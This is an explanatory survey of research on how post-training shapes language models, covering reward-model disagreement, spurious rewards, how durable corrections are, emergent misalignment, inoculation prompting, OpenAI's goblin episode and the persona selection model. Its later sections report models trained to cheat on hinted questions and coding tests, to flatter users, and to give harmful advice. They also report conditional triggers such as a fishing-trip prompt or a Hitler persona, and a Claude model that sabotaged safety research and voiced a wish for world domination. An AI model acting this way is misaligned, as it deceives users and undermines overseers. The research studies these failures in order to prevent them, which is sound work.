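This freedom is harmless for a single reward model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that rewards which differ only by such a term, C(x), lead to the same optimal language model, because Z(x) absorbs the extra factor exp(C(x)/β). The freedom matters when developers combine several reward models, because if each has its own arbitrary C(x), the median or minimum of their scores is meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each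 pair towards a sum of zero.

They also found a kind of underspecification that no such adjustment removes. The team, which included D'Amour and Heller, the leaders of the earlier underspecification study, pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. It then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, giving 25 reward models per task and size. On held-out comparisons of summaries, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

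The reward models disagreed once they were used to choose outputs. In one test, a language model generated 16 responses and each reward model scored them. Two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time, for both summaries and helpful dialogue, at every size. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement because it moved the language model towards text that its own reward model scored highly and others did not. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so part of the disagreement came from pretraining, before any human feedback.

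Eisenstein and colleagues then averaged or otherwise combined five reward models, so that each might correct the others' errors. This worked better than using a single model, particularly when the five came from different pretraining runs. Combining reward models reduces underspecification because the models differ, but it can't correct mistakes they all share. Language models trained to write factual summaries still made them too short, those trained for summary quality still made them too long, and assistants still overused formulaic layouts.

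### Recovering what a reward teaches

A developer who has trained a model against a reward may still not know which behaviours the reward encouraged. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) presents Obj-Disco, a method that tries to recover these behaviours as short, plain-language descriptions, each with a weight.

The method compares versions of a model saved at different points in training. A language model reads the responses whose rewards the current list of objectives explains worst, and suggests descriptions of how they changed, such as "increase response length". The method picks the suggestion that most reduces the unexplained reward. Other language models then check that responses can be scored consistently using that description, and that the scores follow a regular trend during training. If the suggestion passes, the method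 adds it to the list and searches again.

To test a list, Chen and colleagues trained a new model on the recovered objectives alone and scored it on the original reward. With several open-source reward models, it consistently earned more than 90 per cent of what the original model earned. This doesn't show that the two models behave alike, because models can earn the same reward in different ways. People asked which of four responses most resembled one from the original model chose the Obj-Disco model's 35.6 per cent of the time. That was better than the 27.1 per cent for the next best method, but far from a reliable match.

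In a representative run on a public reward model intended to teach helpfulness, Obj-Disco found that the model rewarded specific and clear advice, but also longer answers and greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts. Permissiveness had a weight of 0.08, compared with 0.35 for clear advice, so a developer reading typical outputs could easily have missed it. Across 34 runs, Obj-Disco reported at least one undesirable objective in 58.8 per cent, while checking a fixed list of 15 objectives did so in 44.1 per cent and asking a language model to describe the changes did so in none. A single run that reports no undesirable objective is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound. Obj-Disco also relies on language models as judges, which have their own biases.

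### When random rewards work

The solution p* depends on the reference model as well as the reward, so the same reward can have different effects on different models. In an extreme case, reported in *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, by having it write several solutions to each problem and reinforcing those with above-average rewards. Rewarding correct answers raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of problems, by 29.1 percentage points, while assigning rewards at random raised it by 21.4 points.

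Random rewards often did not improve other families of models, such as Llama 3 and Olmo 2. Shao and colleagues attribute the difference to behaviour learned in pretraining. The Qwen model often reasoned by writing code without running it, and its answers to these problems were more often correct when it did. Training with uninformative rewards increased the share of such solutions from 65 per cent to over 90 per cent. They argue that this increase came from clipping, a limit on how far one update can change the model, which happens to favour behaviour that is already common.

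Others have offered different explanations. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains but attributed them largely to test problems leaking into Qwen's training data. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the dispute, the Qwen model could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems word for word from their first 60 per cent, compared with 3.8 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. On new problems, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Part of the improvement also came from the model getting used to the chat template around the questions, since before training it had scored about as well without the template.

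*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues instead that clipping is too weak to explain the gains from spurious rewards, and that strong models benefit because few of their solutions are wrong, so random rewards seldom reinforce a wrong one. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that Llama could also gain from spurious rewards, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the model from the effect of its solutions' quality by training two versions of Olmo 2 on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from shortly after the start of midtraining. The problems were newly generated arithmetic, so leaked answers can't fully explain the results.

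| Source of the solutions | Model trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain over 16 runs | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pretraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Early midtraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Early midtraining | Early midtraining | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

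The midtrained version gained more from either set of solutions, although both versions were trained on the same text and rewards. Mao and colleagues suggest that this version already had abilities it was not fully using, and that even random updates sometimes brought them out. The gains also depended on the prompt. When they replaced the problems with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version's score rose from 20.5 per cent to as much as 68.5 per cent. Without the instruction, its score never passed 23 per cent.

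Random rewards are too unreliable to use as a training method. Across twelve midtraining versions, their average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three versions. With correct rewards, two versions of Olmo 2 that both started at 3.5 per cent accuracy reached 8.5 and 55 per cent in their best runs. A developer choosing between them by their starting accuracy would have had no reason to prefer either one.

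### Eliciting abilities and creating them

Results like these support the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in their 2023 paper on LIMA, a fine-tuned language model. According to this hypothesis, a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". If that is right, post-training mainly selects among behaviours the base model already has.

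*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* points out that the hypothesis leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" undefined. Critics have taken it to predict that a little fine-tuning should bring a model to its best performance, and have rejected it because many tasks need a lot. The paper proposes measuring the length of the program that must be added to a model to get good performance. On this measure, pretraining makes strong performance possible but may leave the necessary program long, and post-training makes that program much shorter. Post-training can therefore matter a great deal in practice without being the source of the ability.

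*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The trained versions did much better with a single attempt, but the base models solved more problems when each model had many attempts and needed only one success. This could happen if, for example, training raised a model's chance of success per attempt from 5 to 80 per cent, but reduced the share of problems it could solve at all from 90 to 70 per cent. With one attempt per problem, the base model would solve 4.5 per cent of problems on average and the trained model 56 per cent. With 128 attempts, they would solve about 90 and 70 per cent.

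*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) argues that this result holds for tasks that pretraining already covers well. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning produced gains that persisted even with 128 attempts, provided that pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were at the edge of what the model could do. The model learned nothing new from problems that were too easy and made no progress on problems that were too hard.

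*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) adds that the training method alone doesn't determine whether post-training creates a capability or elicits an existing one. Good demonstrations can teach a model something it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning with a strong penalty for diverging from the original model may only amplify what the model can already do.

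The difference between reweighting what a base model could already write and giving it a new ability is also partly a matter of degree. If a solution takes 100 steps and a model gets each right with a probability of 0.9, it completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. Raising the probability of each step to 0.99 raises the success rate to 37 per cent. Under the formula for p*, this is only a reweighting, but for a user it is a new ability.

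Post-training can also do more than change the format of answers. *Represented but misread* (2026) compared what models represent about a text with their judgements about it. After post-training, the models often still represented the information, but their judgements were worse. This was partly caused by how the question drew on the text in the network's early layers, rather than by the final steps that produce the answer. The result supports the hypothesis for how a model represents text, but not for the model as a whole.

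### Does a correction last?

How deeply post-training changes a model matters most when someone trains the model again. People often fine-tune open-weight models after release, and developers may add training stages to their own models. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that such further training tends to undo alignment because of a property it calls elasticity. The paper uses compression to measure how closely a model fits each dataset it was trained on, since a model that predicts a dataset well can also compress it well. It finds that further training changes this fit more for small datasets than for large ones, and alignment datasets are small compared with pretraining datasets.

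The paper reports that the effect grew with model size and the amount of pretraining. "Resist" describes a statistical tendency here and does not imply a goal. The theory depends on an assumption about how the data are distributed, and cost prevented a systematic test across all of pretraining and alignment.

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested durability more directly in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour, and then trained the models further to see whether it returned. In one experiment, a model learned to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a hint in the prompt, such as a claim that a senior researcher said the answer was E. They measured how often a hint pointing to a wrong answer made the model switch to that answer on questions it answered correctly without a hint. For GPT-OSS-20B,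 an open model from OpenAI, the rate rose from 26.1 per cent to 70.3 per cent after the training to cheat.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning on honest answers, reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, and their own method, PEARL. Earlier research had suggested that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response, so a model that starts badly may continue badly. PEARL therefore cuts off cheating responses at random points, has the model continue them, and rewards it for getting back to the right answer.

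| Method | Cheating after suppression | After 2,000 more examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 6.6% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The last column is more worrying for ordinary development, because the cheating rate roughly doubled under every method even though nothing in the reasoning examples encouraged it. The rate stayed well below the original model's 26.1 per cent, so most of the correction remained.

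In another experiment, training the same model on insecure code made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. All three methods reduced the share of such answers from 29.5 per cent to below 4 per cent. After training on 18,000 further examples of insecure code, the share rose to 14.8 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and 6.3 per cent with reinforcement learning, but was still below 2 per cent with PEARL. Training on unrelated reasoning data hardly changed the share.

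On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, PEARL and supervised fine-tuning both allowed about 7.5 per cent cheating after 500 further examples, but supervised fine-tuning held up better after 2,000. He et al. suggest that honest answers to questions with hints precisely target a behaviour with such a specific trigger. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning left cheating at 74.8 per cent and lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary questions to 25.1 per cent.

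These results are a practical example of how models with the same loss can respond differently to fine-tuning. Two corrected models can behave alike when tested but differ after the next round of training. The researchers planted the behaviours, so they knew what to look for, which a developer often won't. But the experiments show that a developer can measure and improve how well a correction survives further training, so elasticity doesn't make every correction temporary.

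### Writing the intention down

Demonstrations and comparisons record the developer's intention only through examples. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are attempts to state that intention in words. The Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them and describes defaults for cases that no instruction covers. In its constitution, Anthropic gives more space to the reasons for the behaviour it wants.

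Developers have to turn a document of this kind into training data before it can affect the loss, for example by having people write demonstrations that follow it. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares responses against written principles, and its choices serve as preference data. A model trained on those choices may learn the judging model's mistakes as well as the principles. Still, developers can test behaviour against a written specification, and outsiders can use it to tell a failure of training from a policy they dislike.

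Specifications have gaps too, particularly where their principles conflict. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, examines helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the three norms that much of the field has settled on. Someone who asks for the largest safe dose of a medicine may be a nurse or a person at risk of self-harm. A full answer would be more helpful to the nurse, but a guarded one would be safer for the person at risk.

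Millière argues that people can often handle conflicts between norms by considering which matters more in the circumstances. In his view, preference training gives a model only dispositions to respond to certain prompts in certain ways, and when two of these conflict, the wording of the prompt determines which prevails. He calls this alignment shallow because it makes unwanted abilities harder to reach without removing them, and because it generalises only to prompts like those in training.

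He considers whether models that reason at length before answering avoid the problem. With DeepSeek R1, an open reasoning model from early 2025, he found cases in which the written reasoning included a safety concern that had no effect on the answer. Millière takes this as evidence that better general reasoning doesn't automatically make a model able to weigh norms. His examples show that such failures occur but not how often, and he acknowledges that OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, did better than GPT-4 on a test of resistance to manipulation. The results for PEARL also suggest that training can reach further into a response than he allows, at least for a behaviour that developers have already identified.

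His point about conflict also applies to the reward, so it does not depend on how well models reason. Suppose a reward model adds a score for helpfulness to a score for safety, each multiplied by a weight. If the better response in every training comparison is both more helpful and safer, any positive weights will fit the data perfectly. But suppose a full answer scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, while a guarded one scores 1 and 2. With equal weights, the full answer wins by 4 to 3. If safety counts three times as much, the guarded answer wins by 7 to 6. Comparisons in which the norms agree can't determine which weights the developer intended. Developers can specify which norm should come first, but to teach a model that priority, they need examples in which following one norm means giving up some of the other.

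## Why does training on one narrow behaviour change others?

Any set of training examples also fits rules that the developer did not intend. Suppose someone fine-tunes an assistant on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contains a security flaw. The assistant could fit these examples by learning to write flawed code, to harm users in general, or to harm them only when the conversation involves programming. These rules can have the same fine-tuning loss because every example is about code and the rules differ only on other subjects. The examples leave behaviour on those subjects underspecified, so it depends on the model's inductive bias, including any bias acquired in pretraining.

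### Flawed code and harmful advice

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on data in which the assistant supplied insecure Python code without warning, although the user had not asked for it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned model then praised Nazis, lied in answer to factual questions and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. This was the original case of emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) distinguishes it from the older finding that fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. In the 2025 experiment, the questions were harmless, such as how to make a quick buck.

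The measured rate of misalignment depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 per cent on a set of 48 that they had registered in advance. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, and the coherence threshold excluded gibberish.

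Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users explicitly asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment. The model learned to write the same insecure code in the second control, so the code alone can't explain the effect. Betley and colleagues proposed that the request matters because it gives the assistant an innocent reason for writing the code.

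Dubiński and colleagues later found that, in this control, the innocent reason had kept GPT-4.1's misbehaviour out of ordinary conversations but had not prevented it altogether. They trained the model on the educational data and then added similar wording about preparing materials for a class to the test questions. The rate of misaligned answers rose from near zero to 7.1 per cent, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with or without the added wording. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 per cent.

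### Misbehaviour behind a condition

Mixing good examples into the training data can have a similar result. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which contained a poisonous ingredient. All the poisonous recipes were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the prompt described the user as bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

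They also trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 per cent of the mix, the model gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time under standard testing, but 22.3 per cent of the time when a system prompt asked for each answer as a Python string. The rule "misbehave when the prompt looks like a coding task" still fitted all the training data, although the helpful conversations had ruled out "misbehave everywhere".

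Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After training on 10,000 helpful examples, a GPT-4o model previously trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. That was still about ten times its rate without the prompt. Good results on standard questions are therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to prompts that resemble some unusual part of its training data, and a developer may not know which part that is.

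### Birds, Wagner and the nineteenth century

Harmless training examples can also produce strange behaviour. *Weird Generalization* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) reports a further set of cases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes one in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, and gave the number of US states as 38. Another model learned to respond like the good Terminator of the second film, but behaved like the evil one when told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set.

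A third dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all requested the same unusual answer format. GPT-4.1 trained on this mixture normally identified itself as ChatGPT, but when a question requested that format, it answered as Hitler might and became broadly misaligned. In tests by Dubiński and colleagues, it gave its name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

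Many people like Wagner, so a filter that checked each example separately for harmful content would probably have kept them all. The answers are far more specific in combination. If each were true of one person in five, and the answers were independent, ten of them would all be true of only about one person in ten million.

### Changing what the same data imply

If training examples affect other behaviour through what they suggest about the assistant, changing their context should change the effect. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inoculation Prompting*. They added a system prompt that asked for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning, then removed it when evaluating the model.

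In their simplest experiment, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught GPT-4.1 both habits. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", which accounted for the Spanish but not the capitals, the model later answered in English and still often used capitals. They also trained a model on equal numbers of Spanish and French answers, adding the prompt only to the Spanish ones, and it reliably answered in French.

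The same method worked on emergent misalignment. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data greatly reduced misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while the model still learned to write insecure code. A prompt that accurately described the flaws in the code also worked. A closely matched prompt that described a coding assistant but left out the flaws did not, so the effect depends on the prompt's meaning.

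Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt works by making the trait less surprising. This could matter because the loss pushes less on tokens the model already expects. If the model gives a training token probability q, the loss pushes up the token's score, before conversion to a probability, with strength 1 − q. For a token of insecure code with probability 0.05, the strength is 0.95. If the prompt raises the probability to 0.9, the strength falls to 0.1, leaving much less pressure to change the model's general behaviour. As evidence, Tan and colleagues taught a small model an invented association between a name and a habit. A prompt with just the name worked as an inoculation only after the model had learned the association.

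The result from one of Tan and colleagues' datasets is harder to explain. Training on unpopular tastes in art and music, such as a liking for solos on an out-of-tune recorder, produced some emergent misalignment, although nothing in the data was harmful. The prompt about malice reduced the effect here as well. Tan and colleagues infer that the model still treats these answers as a sign of ill intent, and that this moves it away from its usual helpful character. A simpler possibility is that any sufficiently odd answer has this effect, whatever it suggests about intent.

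Inoculation can also leave behaviour that certain prompts still trigger. Dubiński and colleagues applied it to the Hitler dataset with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, most of the trained models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler. With the training prompt restored, they did so almost every time, and even with "Never adopt any unexpected characters" they did so in a substantial share of answers. The effect was weaker when a model trained on answers it had written itself. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1 given the exact training prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after such training, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on another model's answers.

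### The goblins

Researchers designed those datasets to produce odd results, but OpenAI came across a similar effect in its own products. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The increase with GPT-5.4 was large enough to prompt a second investigation.

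One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose was called "Nerdy". Under its system prompt, the model was to act as an enthusiastic and playful mentor who would undercut pretension through language. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of all mentions of "goblin". Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as high for Nerdy as for the rest of ChatGPT.

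The prompt explained only part of this. OpenAI compared responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets examined, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality was higher for the responses containing those words. This was an objective mismatch, because OpenAI wanted a playful style and had unknowingly given extra reward for one feature of it.

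The spread was a separate problem. OpenAI applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so the reward left open how the model should write under any other. As goblins became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that can reinforce such a habit:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded responses contain a particular verbal habit.
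3. The habit becomes more common in the responses the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those responses as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more likely to produce the habit.

The fourth step removes the original condition. Once a response becomes a demonstration, training raises the probability of all its tokens, goblins included, whether or not the Nerdy prompt comes with it. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

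OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training. GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy option. OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

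This is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't include a training run without the suspect reward, which would have tested the explanation directly. But the concentration in one personality, the audit of the reward and the goblins in the later fine-tuning data all support the explanation. The case also shows how hard such a side effect is to notice. OpenAI reports that no failed test or jump in a training metric revealed the cause, and that the first clues came from people who found the model's manner odd.

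### The persona selection model

The bird names a person uses, the insecure code they write and their taste for Wagner each suggest something about that person. Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, use this to explain how the effects of training spread to other behaviours. Their persona selection model extends the role-play accounts of base models to post-training. They propose that post-training selects and refines one of the personas a base model can already play, the Assistant, and that this persona's traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

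On this account, a training example is evidence about the Assistant. An example that pairs a request x with a response y shifts weight towards personas that would answer x with y and away from the others. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 0.98 on a careful persona and 0.02 on a malicious one. When writing code, the careful persona leaves a certain flaw 1% of the time and the malicious one 50% of the time. A single example with this flaw, unrequested, multiplies the odds on malice by 50, from 1:49 to 50:49, so the malicious persona's weight rises to just over a half. If the user had asked for the flaw, both personas would have supplied it and the odds would hardly have changed. The same reasoning applies to the educational control and inoculation prompting.

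Taken literally, the calculation predicts more misalignment than Betley's models showed. After three examples the odds on malice would be about 2,500 to 1, and after 6,000 there would be no doubt left, yet the models gave misaligned answers a fifth of the time or less. The gap could arise because a malicious person may answer many questions normally, because other personas also fit the data, and because gradient descent doesn't perform exact Bayesian updates. Marks and colleagues also say that post-training leaves a distribution over Assistants, which the prompt can narrow further. With these allowances, the account predicts the direction of a shift in behaviour much better than its size.

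Anthropic's summary of the theory, *The persona selection model*, reports that teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the training prompts explicitly asked it to cheat, it no longer expressed that desire. Anthropic compares the two cases to a child who learns to bully and a child who learns to play a bully in a school play.

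Other evidence comes from networks' internal activity. Sparse autoencoders break this activity into many features, some of which match recognisable concepts. Marks and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4o in which one feature had the most control over emergent misalignment. Strengthening it increased misaligned answers and weakening it reduced them. The same feature was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, which suggests that fine-tuning had drawn on something the model had learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) likewise found that directions of activity linked to particular personas appeared early in the pretraining of Olmo 3 and remained stable.

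Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased. Features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features that post-training creates, so researchers may find more pretraining features even if they are not more common.

Anthropic leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant persona explains. At one extreme, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. At the other, it resembles an operating system on which the Assistant runs, with no goals beyond simulating the character well. Anthropic also doubts whether the account will stay accurate as post-training grows, since models learn to simulate people during pretraining. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) draws a testable prediction from the strong version of the theory, which is that examining the base model should explain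 all of the finished model's behaviour.

The theory is harder to test against unusual behaviour. When an assistant says that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, few human personas seem to fit. Marks and colleagues attribute such errors to the network simulating the Assistant imperfectly. That may be right, but if the theory attributes humanlike behaviour to the persona and everything else to faulty simulation, testing it requires an independent way to tell which of them caused a given behaviour.

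### Inference or accident?

Nadaf contrasts two explanations of why narrow training has broad effects. On the "inference" account, which includes the persona selection model, bad examples change the model's estimate of what kind of author it is simulating, and that estimate affects its output on every subject. On the "accumulation" account, the broad effects are a by-product of optimisation, because training changes whichever parameters help with the narrow task and some of those parameters also affect other behaviour.

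Nadaf looked for a persona representation in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. He compared the model's internal activity as it read identical responses after system prompts that described the speaker as either reckless or cautious. The differences isolated a small set of directions, much of it shared across four unrelated subjects. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while removing those directions from its activity. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

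These results fit the inference account. So does the finding that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects increased broad misalignment, as expected if bad advice on several subjects is better evidence of a generally bad adviser. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so that experiment doesn't show that they are needed only for the spread to other behaviours. Nadaf extracted the directions from a model that had already been post-trained, so they may not come from pretraining.

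Other measurements from the same study fit the theory poorly. The first step of training on insecure code pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on the same code with an educational request. But by the study's scale-free measure, a first step on harmless chat pushed it further than the first step on insecure code, and further than the total change in the finished misaligned models. After full training, the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. The educational version was the control that originally defined emergent misalignment, but in this model it did not produce fewer misaligned answers.

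Another possible explanation is that general misalignment is a more stable solution than misalignment on one subject and has a lower loss, as argued in research summarised in *Follow the Gradient* (2026). Liu and colleagues similarly found that, among solutions with equal loss, training drifts towards flatter ones. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for models that fitted the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. They found no strong examples, but they searched on only one narrow fine-tuning task, and better solutions may exist that their schedules didn't reach. They also found that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, even in its base version, could predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The pattern of misbehaviour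 therefore depends partly on structure that was already in the model before fine-tuning.

The explanations may overlap, since an existing persona representation could make the broad solution easy to reach. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says the cause "remains contested". It also cites evidence that rescoring identical answers with a different judge or threshold substantially changes the measured rate, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Some of the disagreement between studies may therefore come from the measurements.

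### A line between two subjects

A developer can try to predict the spread without settling its cause. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice on others, such as do-it-yourself repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed the equation

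Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + β · Φ⁻¹(p_in)

Here p_in is the rate of the behaviour on the subject used in training and p_out is the rate on another subject. Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. Its inverse Φ⁻¹, called the probit transform, turns 50 per cent into 0, 84.1 per cent into 1 and 97.7 per cent into 2. When both rates are transformed this way, the results for each pair of subjects lie close to a straight line with intercept α and slope β.

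The slope depends on which layers training changes. For unsafe advice that spread from medicine to repairs, the slope was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the first three layers and 0.37 when they updated only the last three. To illustrate the difference, suppose that α is −0.5 in both cases, a value invented for this example.

| Unsafe medical advice | Unsafe repair advice, first layers (β = 0.63) | Unsafe repair advice, last layers (β = 0.37) |
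|---|---|---|
| 15.9% | 12.9% | 19.2% |
| 50.0% | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| 84.1% | 55.2% | 44.8% |
| 97.7% | 77.6% | 59.5% |

With these numbers, updating the last layers reduces the spread only once the behaviour appears in more than half of the medical answers. Mukherjee and colleagues also claim a benefit only when the model has learned the trained behaviour well. Across ten pairs of subjects and five models, updating the last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons.

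Changing the learning rate, shortening the run or strengthening the penalty on large parameters had little effect on the slope. These common ways of restraining fine-tuning mostly moved a model along the same line, reducing unsafe advice on repairs chiefly by reducing it on medicine. They therefore don't suit a developer who wants the full trained behaviour without its side effects. The layer effect also doesn't extend to sycophancy, which appeared on new subjects about as often as on the training subject whichever layers Mukherjee and colleagues updated.

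They tested prediction by fitting the line to four models and using it to predict the fifth. An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. Some models departed from the common line. When unsafe advice spread from extreme sports to medicine, Olmo 3 had a slope of 0.16, while the other models' slopes ranged from 0.39 to 0.66.

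The method also needs measurements on both subjects from earlier models before it can predict anything about a new one. A developer could use it to estimate a model's rate of unsafe repair advice from its rate of unsafe medical advice, but it would not have helped OpenAI identify mentions of goblins as something to measure.

### Which prompts contain a behaviour?

Mukherjee and colleagues measured spread between subjects, whereas the mentions of goblins spread between system prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied that second kind of spread in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two base models to mention goblins, reason briefly, flatter users or exploit flaws in coding tests. They trained each behaviour separately under each of 15 system prompts, which gave 120 fine-tuned versions. For each version, they calculated how much more often the behaviour appeared under its training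 prompt than, on average, under the others. A large difference means that the behaviour spread little to the other prompts.

One proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona, which influences its behaviour under every prompt, and local personas that particular prompts bring out. Training under a prompt that resembles the default should change the default persona, so the trained behaviour should spread widely. Training under a more distinctive prompt should keep the behaviour local. Before fine-tuning, researchers measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its state with no added prompt. This distance had an average correlation of 0.72 with how well the behaviour stayed contained in Qwen3-4B, and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. A behaviour trained under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely because that prompt hardly changes the default.

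The order of training also affects how far a behaviour spreads. When Qwen3-4B was first trained to mention goblins with no system prompt, and then to flatter users under other prompts, the flattery spread further. The gap in flattery between the training prompt and the rest fell from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points. Commercial models go through many stages of training, so a distinctive personality prompt may confine a behaviour less well in them than in a single experiment.

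Zhao and colleagues turned the idea into a method for limiting spread. They add a term to the fine-tuning loss:

loss = task loss + average KL(f₀ ‖ f), measured under the default prompt

The original model is f₀ and the model in training is f. The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises changes to the model's responses, as in RLHF, but only under the default prompt, so the model can still change under the training prompt. The table shows how often each behaviour appeared after training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", first under that prompt and then averaged over the other prompts.

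| Model and behaviour | Ordinary training | With the added penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0%, then 39.4% | 61.0%, then 4.5% |
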